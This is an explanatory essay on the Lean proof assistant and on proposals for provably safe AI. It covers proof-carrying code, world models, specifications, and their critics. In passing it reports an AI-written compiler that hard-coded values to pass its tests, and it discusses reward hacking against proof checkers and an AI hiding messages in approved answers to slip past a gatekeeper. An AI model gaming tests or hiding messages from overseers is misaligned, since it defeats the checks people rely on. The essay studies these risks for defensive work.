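# Lean and guaranteed safe AI: formal verification in proposals for provable safety

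## Lean, the Lean FRO and the proposals for provable safety

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. An engineer writes the requirement in a formal language, called a specification, and supplies a proof that a computer can check step by step. Chip makers have used these methods routinely since about 2000. A few teams have gone much further, most famously with seL4, a small operating system core with proofs of its properties.

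Since 2023 several AI researchers have proposed letting a powerful AI act, or run its code, only when a machine-checked proof shows that the result meets a written safety requirement. The obvious candidate today for checking those proofs is Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant (software for writing proofs and checking them mechanically). Whether Lean can do what the proposals require depends on what a checked proof establishes, which is easiest to see in a program of a few lines.

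### A sorting program and its proof

Suppose a programmer wants to sort lists of whole numbers. The natural requirement is that the output should be in order. In Lean:

```lean
def InOrder (ys : List Nat) : Prop := ys.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
```

`Nat` stands for the numbers from zero up, and `Prop` marks the definition as a statement that can be true or false. A list counts as in order when each number in it is no larger than any number that comes later. Here is a program that meets the requirement, with its proof:

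```lean
def cheat (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem cheat_inOrder (xs : List Nat) : InOrder (cheat xs) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program `cheat` throws its input away and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the theorem is true and Lean accepts it. Nothing is wrong with the proof. The trouble is that the programmer forgot to ask for the output to be a rearrangement of the input. A better specification adds this:

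```lean
def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, InOrder (f xs) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

In words: for every list `xs`, the output of `f` is in order and is a permutation of `xs`. Now `cheat` fails on every list except the empty one. An honest program has to do some work:

```lean
def place (x : Nat) : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => [x]
  | y :: ys => if x ≤ y then x :: y :: ys else y :: place x ys

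def sort : List Nat → List Nat
  | [] => []
  | x :: xs => place x (sort xs)
```

The function `place` puts one number into a list, just before the first number that is at least as large. To sort a list, `sort` takes off the first number, sorts the rest, and places the first number back in. The proof that this only rearranges the input runs as follows:

```lean
theorem place_perm (x : Nat) (ys : List Nat) :
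    (place x ys).Perm (x :: ys) := by
  induction ys with
  | nil => exact .refl _
  | cons y ys ih =>
    simp only [place]
    split
    · exact .refl _
    · exact (ih.cons y).trans (.swap x y ys)

theorem sort_perm (xs : List Nat) : (sort xs).Perm xs := by
  induction xs with
  | nil => exact .refl _
  | cons x xs ih => exact (place_perm x (sort xs)).trans (ih.cons x)
```

Both proofs use induction on the length of the list. Placing `x` into an empty list or at the front of a longer one is trivial. If `x` goes further down, the induction hypothesis `ih` covers the shorter list, and swapping two neighbours completes the proof. The proof of the second theorem applies the first theorem each time `sort` places a number. The other half of the specification, that the output is in order, needs a longer proof with the same structure.

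The lines after `by` are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. Lean runs them to produce the proof itself, called a proof term, which is written in a much smaller core language. It then passes the term to the kernel, the small part of the system that checks each proof step and that users must trust. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a value of that type, so checking a proof is a form of type checking, much like when a compiler rejects code that adds a number to a word. The kernel works out the term's type and accepts the theorem only if that type matches the statement.

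Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives an example of it rejecting a proof in his March 2026 talk *Lean*. He defines a number n as odd if there is a k such that n = 2k + 1. A proof that 3 is odd must therefore supply k. Lean accepts k = 1 and rejects k = 2, since 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

This division of labour is deliberate. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that isolating a small kernel lets users benefit from an elaborate system without having to trust all of it. Lean can also export a finished proof term for a separate program to recheck. One such checker, nanoda, is written in Rust. Another, described in *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026), is written in Lean itself, and parts of it have been proved correct. Carneiro's work on that proof has already uncovered one soundness bug, a flaw that could let a false theorem through.

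But no number of checkers would have caught `cheat`. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement anyone intended.

Testing `sort` on a million lists without finding a fault still leaves infinitely many lists untried, whereas the theorem covers every list. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura describes this as the difference between confidence and a guarantee. He adds that a capable system can overfit to any fixed set of tests, and cites an AI-written C compiler that hard-coded values to pass its test suite. "A proof cannot be gamed," he writes. That is right about the program but too strong about the specification. The proof that `cheat` met the weak requirement succeeded, although a single test on the list 3, 1, 2 would have exposed the fault.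 De Moura himself calls testing and proof complementary, and this example supports that view.

He also suggests making specifications easier to get right by writing a slow program that is obviously correct and using it as the specification. The function `sort` above is slow on long lists, but an AI could write a faster one and prove that the two return the same output on every input. De Moura tried this with a function on trees. He wrote three lines, and the AI returned about 70 lines of optimized code and proof.

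### The organization behind Lean

De Moura began Lean in 2013. For years it was a research project with a tiny team, and it grew mainly because mathematicians took it up. By May 2026, when de Moura gave a talk also titled *Lean*, their shared library, Mathlib, held more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors. AI companies took up Lean after the mathematicians did, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem.

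De Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) in July 2023 as a non-profit under Convergent Research, an incubator for scientific organizations. Its five-year mission, according to Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* page, is to improve Lean's scalability, usability, documentation and proof automation, and to make the project self-sustaining. After the five years, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the FRO will disband and a non-profit foundation will take over, as happened with Rust and Linux. The FRO employs about 20 engineers, with de Moura as chief architect and Ullrich as head of engineering.

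Philanthropy pays for most of this. Simons Foundation International gave $5 million. In July 2025 the FRO announced $10 million from Alex Gerko, split equally between the FRO and a new Mathlib Initiative. According to the Lean FRO's *About* page, its supporters also include the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the Richard Merkin Foundation, and in July 2026 Amazon's automated reasoning group announced the largest single donation in the FRO's history.

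De Moura works in that same group at Amazon Web Services, which is a little awkward because his essay argues that no single vendor should control the verification platform and that a company supplying both the AI and the verifier has a conflict of interest. The FRO answers that Lean is open source and that anyone can write a rival kernel, which is a fairly good answer when the concern is catching a bad proof.

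On July 25, 2026, the researcher Ramana Kumar published a bogus, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The proof exploited an error in how the kernel handles certain inductive types (types that a user defines by listing the ways to build their members). Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. The FRO pushed a fix within an hour of his report, according to the postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The rival kernel nanoda did not share the bug. But Kumar also showed that one proof could exploit this bug and a separate one in nanoda at the same time, according to the Lean Language Reference's notes on Lean 4.32.2 (2026).

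The Lean FRO's current roadmap, *Year 4 - Part 1 Roadmap* (2026), reflects this episode. It covers six months, from September 2026 to February 2027, because the FRO decided that the field now moves too fast for yearly plans. Under the heading of trust, the FRO wants to make outside checking routine for every user. A new command, `lake check`, will export a development and recheck it, and a stricter `--paranoid` setting will run every kernel that ships with Lean. The FRO also promises further checks to harden the official kernel, and better performance for software verification.

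Much of the rest concerns AI. The FRO plans to turn lean-beam, the interface through which AI agents use Lean, from a preview into a product. It also runs three AI projects. In Tau Ceti, AI agents write mathematics following a plan that humans own. In Hex, FRO staff write specifications for algebra software, and AI agents write the code and proofs. Palomar is a public registry of results that Lean has verified. The FRO has dropped a debugger from its plans, on the grounds that AI agents already find and fix bugs well enough.

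### What the FRO claims about AI

De Moura's case for Lean in the age of AI is about software. He reports that by early 2026 AI was already writing a quarter or more of new code at Google and Microsoft, and that people had stopped reading it carefully. He proposes making the AI prove its code correct, with a small, independent kernel as the final check.

De Moura's main example is zlib, a widely used compression library. Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI, converted it to Lean with little human guidance, got the Lean version to pass the library's existing tests, and then proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The first version of the theorem covered inputs under a gigabyte. The result is impressive, but the theorem, like the weaker "the output is in order", leaves out part of what the program should do. A "compressor" that copied its input unchanged would satisfy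 it if the decompressor did the same. The tests are therefore still needed, as is human judgment about which theorem to prove. De Moura himself says in his March talk that humans still have to read a formal specification and confirm that it matches what they meant.

De Moura and the FRO do not claim in these writings that proofs in Lean could control an advanced AI. The nearest they come is a line in the March talk, "The kernel's soundness is AI safety infrastructure," on a slide about reward hacking, where an AI in training learns to collect its reward without doing the task. If the reward is for proofs that Lean accepts, training will tend to find any hole in the kernel. Similarly, the Lean manual classes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, and it lists "unaligned AI" alongside proof competitions with large prizes among the high-risk cases that call for the strictest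 checks. Both passages are about whether an AI has cheated on a proof. De Moura touches on what an AI may do in the world only once, when he remarks that a specification for an AI safety monitor would encode values as well as logic.

### Where Lean appears in the three proposals

Other people make that claim, in three proposals. In September 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that AI at human level or beyond is worth deploying only if it is software that carries a proof of its own compliance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), published in May 2024 by Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 others, including Tegmark and Omohundro, sets out a general framework with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. The third proposal is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research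 and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024. Its current thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), is by Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Lean plays a small part in the proposals for provable safety. Tegmark and Omohundro list it with other proof assistants, including Coq and Isabelle, and note that it had over 100,000 machine-checked theorems at the time. They mention it again when they call for large databases of verified programs. But to show how little a human would need to trust, they use Metamath, whose proof checker is 300 lines of Python.

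Tegmark and Omohundro say that humans need only understand the specifications and the simple code of the verifier. That requirement is much easier to meet with Metamath, their example, than with Lean. De Moura puts the size of a suitable kernel at a few thousand lines, roughly ten times that of the Metamath verifier. Lean's kernel also does more: it infers types, evaluates expressions and checks the definitions of inductive types, which is where the July bug was.

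Dalrymple and colleagues do not name Lean in the body of their paper. They imagine training an AI that interacts only with an unspecified "formal theorem-prover" and so learns little about the outside world. They too say that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, and cite Metamath's creator, Norman Megill.

Ammann does not name Lean either. She lists proof assistants, with their small trusted kernels, among five traditions for the programme to draw on, along with databases, version control, compilers and category theory. She also thinks the existing tools are inadequate in their current form, since "today's proof infrastructure was designed for humans." ARIA wants a new back end in which many AI agents can work in parallel without waiting for a single kernel, and in which programs and proofs are stored as structured objects instead of text files.

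Lean is a candidate for one component of these schemes, the part that checks proofs, but the Lean FRO is not an author of the agenda. It does have personal ties to the agenda's authors. Clark Barrett, one of the 17, sits with de Moura on the steering committee of CSLib, a Lean library for computer science. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation has joined Signal and the FRO in Signal Shot, which a June 2026 talk from the Lean FRO (2026) describes as an attempt to verify the Signal messaging protocol and its Rust code in Lean. That project is about secure messaging and falls far short of a provably safe AI. It is also quite possible that these schemes will use a different proof checker. De Moura expects AI to become Lean's main user and the FRO is rebuilding its tools accordingly, while ARIA is paying for infrastructure designed on that assumption from the start.

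## Proof-carrying code: accepting an AI's work without trusting the AI

In his 1998 thesis, the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, a way to run a stranger's program safely. The stranger sends a proof along with the program, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. Early uses covered modest properties such as type safety, which rules out errors like treating a number as a memory address. Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to a powerful AI that supplies both the program and the proof. If the proof is valid, it does not matter whether the AI was honest or malicious.

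Most AI safety research tries to make an AI trustworthy, or to find out whether it is. Proof-carrying code would make both unnecessary for whatever the specification covers. Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that no other approach can work.

### From a learned skill to a locked chip

Take a delivery drone that must stay inside a permitted area. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, its software would come about like this:

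1. An AI learns to fly the drone, probably by training a neural network on a great many flights.
2. People write the specification, with AI help: in every situation that a mathematical model of the drone allows, the drone stays inside the area.
3. An AI writes an ordinary program that flies as well as the network does.
4. An AI also writes a proof that the program meets the specification.
5. A checker built into the drone accepts or rejects the proof. If it rejects the proof, the program does not run.

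The AI may write the code and the proof, but not the checker. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought that writing those two was the hard part. People had done both for seL4, but only with "gargantuan effort", and the scheme requires doing both quickly and for a great deal of software.

The last step depends on what they call provably compliant hardware, meaning hardware that provably meets its own specification. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key and a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI) that refuses to run code without a valid proof. A provable contract is secure hardware that checks a formal condition before it allows a physical action, much as a blockchain's "smart contract" checks a condition before it releases a payment. Provable meta-contracts control how people create and change these contracts, for example by setting a voting procedure. One application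 is a GPU that needs a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep working, so whoever issues the tokens can shut an AI down by stopping the supply.

These checks don't restrain an AI that can use a computer without them. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want a global industry standard that makes the checks compulsory for everyone who provides sufficiently powerful hardware. They would start with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, then move on to GPUs and the factories that make them. Getting such a standard adopted would be an enormous political project that formal verification can't help with.

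### Why checking is cheap

A computer checks a proof by going through it once and confirming that each step follows from earlier ones. The Metamath checker does this in time proportional to the length of the proof. Finding a proof by blind search can take far longer, because the number of possible strings of symbols grows exponentially with their length, so doubling the length squares the number of candidates.

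Tegmark and Omohundro point out that splitting a proof in two makes it far easier to find. If a proof is 40 symbols long and each symbol has two possible values, there are 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about 1.1 trillion. Given a statement that the proof passes through halfway, the prover can search for each half separately. The two searches cover 2²⁰ candidates each, about 2.1 million in all, or roughly 500,000 times fewer. In general, 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ is exponentially smaller than 2²ⁿ. The proof about `sort` was split this way, by first proving a smaller fact about `place`.

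Dividing the search helps only if the prover has a good guess at the halfway statement. If it has to run both searches for each of 2²⁰ possible statements, the total comes to 2⁴¹ candidates, twice as many as in the undivided search. Tegmark and Omohundro expected language models to supply good guesses, since good programmers usually have an informal argument for why their code works and a model could start from the same kind of argument.

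Their evidence in 2023 was fairly thin. The best of it was a Meta system that had proved 82.6% of Metamath's theorems. The evidence is much stronger now. The mathematician Thomas Hales spent years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to his *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), that proof took about 20 work-years and has about 500,000 lines. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem produced 13 million lines in 11 days. The number of lines is a poor measure, because AI-written proofs tend to be bloated: the company Math Inc. cut one of its own from about 500,000 lines to 200,000. Even allowing for that, the difference between 20 work-years and 11 days is large.

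### The "only path" argument

In their paper's subtitle, Tegmark and Omohundro call the scheme "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's). They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in all models has a proof. Because even the largest computer has only finitely many states, they reason that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way, and a malicious one will then use it. They conclude that humanity needs technology that can be proved safe.

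In logic, a model of some axioms is any structure in which they all hold. Most interesting axioms have many models, including strange ones nobody intended, and Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that hold in every model. The argument would therefore fail for a program with unlimited memory. Such a program might never do any harm, however long it ran, and still have no safety proof, because the harm would happen only in a strange model, after a "number" of steps larger than every ordinary number, where no AI could exploit it.

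The premise that computers are finite avoids this problem. If a machine has finitely many states, one can in principle list every state it can reach and confirm that none is unsafe. That list is itself a proof, so Gödel's theorem is unnecessary. But a machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. A proof can therefore exist but be far too long for anyone to find or write down, so engineers' failure to prove a system safe does not show that it has a flaw.

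Tegmark and Omohundro concede that infrastructure could be safe without anyone having a proof, but they argue that people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate. This argument is better than the one from Gödel and does not depend on it.

The premise about the adversary has a weakness too, because a violation can be as hard to find as a proof. For any document, some string of bits would work as a forged digital signature. People rely on signatures anyway because nobody knows a feasible way to find that string, though for most signature schemes nobody has proved that no such way exists. Tegmark and Omohundro use signatures in their provable contracts and present cryptography as a model, so they too accept safeguards that an attacker could defeat with a lucky enough guess.

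Still, assuming that an AI will miss a flaw looks riskier than it did in 2023. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), AI models "got really good at finding bugs" in 2026.

The most serious difficulty is that all of this reasoning is about a mathematical description of a machine, which the real machine may not match. Memory chips store bits as tiny electric charges, packed so closely that heavy use of one row of memory can disturb the rows beside it. Rowhammer attacks exploit this to change data that a program has no permission to access. A safety proof that assumes memory keeps what the program wrote there is still mathematically valid, but its conclusion can be false for the actual chip. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Rowhammer in their 2024 paper, and Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which someone hides an extra component in a chip to open a back door later.

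Tegmark and Omohundro nonetheless write that compliant hardware makes violations "provably physically impossible". Their list of open problems is more cautious. It includes finding ways to bound the error between a device and its mathematical model, proving that a device will detect tampering, and designing chips that inspectors can examine for hidden flaws. These are sensible goals, but inspectors would have to establish by measurement that a chip matches its model, and an adversary can manipulate measurements.

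The paper also alternates between concluding that proof is likely the only way to avoid existential risk and that it may be the only guaranteed solution. The second conclusion is close to a tautology if "guaranteed" means "having a proof", but if it means safe in the real world, proof alone is not enough. A proof can remove every flaw the model can represent, which would leave an attacker much less to exploit.

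### What happens to the neural network

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, a view they call controversial. They think networks are too messy to verify. In their account, a network's strength is learning, because small changes to its numbers produce small changes in its behaviour, which lets training improve it step by step. After training, they argue, the network is just one way of carrying out a computation, and ordinary code could do the job as fast.

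They see two ways to get that code. An AI could write it directly, just as a physicist with an intuitive grasp of falling objects can also write down the equations. Or researchers could extract it from the network through mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what a network has learned. They worry that an AI may need human-level intelligence to write out everything it knows, in which case the first method wouldn't work until the dangerous systems already existed.

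The direct route now works for conventional software, as Claude's conversion of zlib shows, but extraction has gone less well. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, which has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now works on catching misbehaviour and tracing its causes, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team had already moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

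Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, is more hopeful. His working hypothesis is that networks looked tangled mainly because of ordinary, mostly fixable problems. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Even if he is right, much work would remain to get from understanding neurons to having a program with a proof. There may also be no compact program for much of what a language model has learned. Code that reproduced a vast store of facts and exceptions might be as hard to verify as the network.

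Tegmark and Omohundro also describe a more modest version of the scheme, in which even an inscrutable AI could be required to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. Nobody would then need to understand the network, but compliant hardware runs only code that comes with a proof, so the network itself would still need one. One solution would be to prove something about the container the network runs in, such as that the network's output can go only to the checker. This would be much easier to prove than a theorem about the network's behaviour, although it has the same problem with physical hardware.

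### Trusting a proof of 17 million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Nobody can read 17 million lines in a day, so this was a good test of whether people can accept an AI's work without following it.

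The communities applied four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier on his blog, Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He begins with whether the formal statement matches the informal one. As an example he gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it forgets to exclude zero. He also looked at about 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code, and found around 38 where the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had never said that it did.)

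This part was easy for the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a formal statement that experts had vetted, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes it. The statement is that, leaving aside s = 1 and the negative even numbers, every point s where the Riemann zeta function equals zero has real part 1/2. The communities put this statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement.

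The library also had to compile, and compiling Lean code can mean running programs that its author wrote. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His computer then ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A gatekeeper that had to run an AI's code to find out whether the code was safe to run would defeat its purpose. The remedy is to check an export of the proof that contains only data, as the communities did.

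The exported Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was about 62 gigabytes. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the checker con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to check it on 64 threads. Another checker, nanoda, took about 28 minutes on 80 threads. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and no other unproved assumptions. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his own checks gave the same results.

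Breitner had just written con-leche in response to the bugs in Lean's kernel. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound. The proof addresses errors in Lean's logic as well as errors in the program. Breitner considers the fear of devious AI provers theoretical so far, because he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. His observation offers only limited reassurance about a system meant to contain a hostile AI.

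On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Anthropic colleagues and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it the next day in a five-hour run. People still do not fully understand the argument. Rubinstein's 265-page draft explanation reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others, none of which it proves outright.

This strongly supports Tegmark and Omohundro's central claim that people can rely on a proof they have not understood. They described the verifier as a few hundred lines of code, but the trusted base here (everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean) was larger. It included Mathlib's definitions, the tools that compared the statements, and the hardware.

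It also helped that the statement was short and that experts had settled it before the proof existed. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that a careless rush to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage. Buzzard describes a harder case, the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of it. The statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in the AI-written library Tau Ceti, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He says the fact that Axiom's code proves the statement is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

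That is reasonable for a classification, because a list with a mistake in it would very probably be false, and a false statement should have no proof. The same reasoning does not apply to safety, because the typical mistake in a safety requirement is to make it too weak, as in the first attempt at specifying a sorting program, and a weaker requirement is easier to prove.

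## World models and specifications: can real-world safety be written down?

The theorem about `sort` concerns only lists of numbers. A safety theorem about a delivery drone has to cover wind, batteries and people, and it needs a definition of an accident. The framework of Dalrymple and colleagues therefore includes a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, alongside the specification and the verifier. Most of the argument since 2024 has been about the world model and the specification.

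### What "guaranteed safe" means

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines an AI system as guaranteed safe if a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier together give it a quantitative safety guarantee that meets three criteria. The specification must express how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier's guarantee, which may be a proof or a bound on a probability, must hold relative to the world model. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, erring on the side of including too many possibilities.

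An appendix to the paper gives the same definition in symbols:

- A policy π picks the system's next action, given everything it has observed and done so far.
- A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what the system observes next and what state the world ends up in.
- A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a score, ψ(π, m), between 0 and 1.
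- A verifier computes that score, or a range of values for it. The system qualifies if the result is in a range that people have declared permissible.

The world model returns a set of distributions because often nobody knows the right one. Suppose strong gusts hit the drone on between 1% and 5% of flights, and a gust blows it out of its permitted area one time in 1,000. The model includes a distribution for every gust rate in that range. If the specification scores a policy by its worst-case chance of staying inside, the score is 1 − 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.99995, which means one escape in 20,000 flights.

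Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Component | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | None, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | None | Everything people might want, in every context |
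| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | A sound bound with a proof that people can read |

They consider only the top three verifier levels strong. A level 8 verifier searches for failures and can report, after a finite time, how much it has left unsearched. Level 9 requires a bound that the true probability of failure cannot exceed. In an ordinary proof, that bound is zero. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to understand and check.

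A Lean proof would normally be at level 9, or at level 10 if it is as short as the one about `sort`. But Lean would accept a flawless level 9 proof even if it rested on a bad world model.

### What a proof is worth when the model may be wrong

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the world model weaken a safety guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably meets the specification for n steps. Then the policy will meet the specification in the real world for those n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, because the proof applies as long as the model stays right.

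With ε = 0.0001, the bound is about 0.90 for 1,000 steps and 0.37 for 10,000. A controller that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in less than three hours. Keeping the bound at 0.99 for that long would require an ε of about one in a million.

The multiplication is valid only if ε bounds the chance of an error at each step given that no earlier step has failed. A model that always fails on exactly one of 10,000 steps, chosen at random, has a 0.0001 chance of failing on any particular step but is certain to fail overall. If we know only the error rate for each step taken separately, the guaranteed chance of success is just 1 − nε, which is zero for 10,000 steps at ε = 0.0001.

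It is also hard to estimate ε from measurements. About 30,000 consecutive steps without an error would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that ε is at most 0.0001, but only if errors are independent and the test steps resemble those in real use. The test steps may well differ from those in real use, because an AI that searches for a high-scoring plan will tend to find plans that exploit the model's mistakes. Yu (2026) likewise warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe.

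Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, study one way such mistakes can persist. They call a set of models misspecified if, for some action, even the closest model in the set differs from reality. An agent limited to such a set can settle into harmful behaviour because its own actions generate data that seem to confirm its beliefs. The paper is about the AI's own beliefs about the world, but designers could have the same problem if they corrected a world model using only data from actions the verifier had allowed.

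### Two machines that make DNA

How good the model must be depends heavily on the specification. Both sides argue about DNA synthesis machines, which make DNA to order. One possible requirement is that the machine refuses every order on a fixed list:

```lean
def Refuses (accepts : String → Bool) (banned : List String) : Prop :=
  ∀ s ∈ banned, accepts s = false
```

Proving this about the machine's software would be easy by today's standards. The world model has to cover only whether the machine's chip runs the program correctly and whether anyone can bypass it. The proof involves no biology because experts have already put their judgement into the list, so the theorem would hold even if they had left out something dangerous.

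If the machine must prove that whatever it makes is harmless to people, the specification has to define harm. The world model has to predict what the product would do to anyone exposed to it, and perhaps what other people might do with it. Building that model would take a research programme in biology, because a proof assistant can't supply the missing facts.

Dalrymple and colleagues count machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens among the "low-hanging fruit", but in a later example an AI must verify that the risk from any given sequence is below a conservative bound.

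Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, criticizes the harder version in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says it would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro replied in a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in early 2025. He said that he and Tegmark had assumed a machine that makes only the sequences on an approved list, drawn up by a body such as a biosafety board.

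A list of approved orders is safer than a list of banned ones, because a missing entry blocks a harmless order instead of letting a dangerous one through. But Tegmark and Omohundro did write of designs that are "provably safe for humans" in their 2023 paper, so Hatfield-Dodds did not invent that harder goal. Omohundro now defends the easier goal of access control, which is feasible and well worth having.

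Ammann defends the more ambitious approach of checking for one ability that a dangerous product of a certain kind must have, and rejecting everything that might have it, including some useful medicines. The logic is sound, but the check would cover only that kind of danger, and she says the full plan is beyond current capabilities.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson published a critique that Ammann ranks with Hatfield-Dodds's talk as the most substantive she knows. Proofs apply to systems of symbols. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, so a proof can at best cover a rough approximation of the world for a short time. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers formally verified that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but they proved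 nothing about the landing.

Ammann answers that a model can be imprecise and still be sound, meaning everything it implies is true. A model might give only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature, but a proof can use that limit if it is correct. In the online discussion of the paper, a defender of Dalrymple and colleagues adds that the model needs to predict only the variables that matter to the specification.

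This answer is good in principle, but it is hard to find limits that are both true and tight enough to be useful, and Ammann's main example gives it little support. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represents the rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot beats most people. As Ammann notes, the simulation has no certified error bound, so the model is good but not sound. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on her reply, calls the claim that useful sound approximations are feasible "risible". That goes too far, since engineers already build adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers, where they know or control the surroundings.

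Dickson also objects that nobody could collect enough data on initial conditions. Predicting what a virus does to a body, for example, would require knowing the state of that body in great detail. Ammann replies that this matters only for exact predictions. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring. Without friction, its energy, ½mv² + ½kx², never changes. If the energy is at most E at the start, the weight will never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, wherever it began. Ammann's reply fully answers the objection for systems like this. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow until the limits are too wide to be useful, and Ammann accepts that her approach suits domains that chaos does not dominate.

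Dickson also argues that the most important threats are too complex to model because they involve people. Proving that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone would require knowing who will read it and what they will do with it. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that an accurate and understandable model of a person may be impossible. They instead propose a nondeterministic model, which lists everything a person might do without assigning probabilities, and they require the proof to cover every possibility. For example, if a person can move at up to 10 metres per second and the drone needs two seconds to climb out of reach, staying 20 metres away is enough regardless of what the person intends.

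That works well for collisions but fails for conversation, because a person might do almost anything after reading a persuasive message, so no interesting message would pass. Ammann concedes that safe chatbots are not a promising use. To stop an AI from hiding a message in an approved answer, she would also require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. With 1,024 acceptable answers, its choice among them could convey ten bits. But most useful tasks have many good answers. For example, there are endless correct programs for sorting a list.

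Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that good enough world models must exist. Their reasoning is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that a world predictable enough for this is predictable enough to model with sufficient accuracy. The inference is weak because the AI's knowledge may be in a form no human can audit. The AI can also correct its plan as it goes, so it may never need an accurate long-range forecast. Finally, an attacker needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the gatekeeper might approve.

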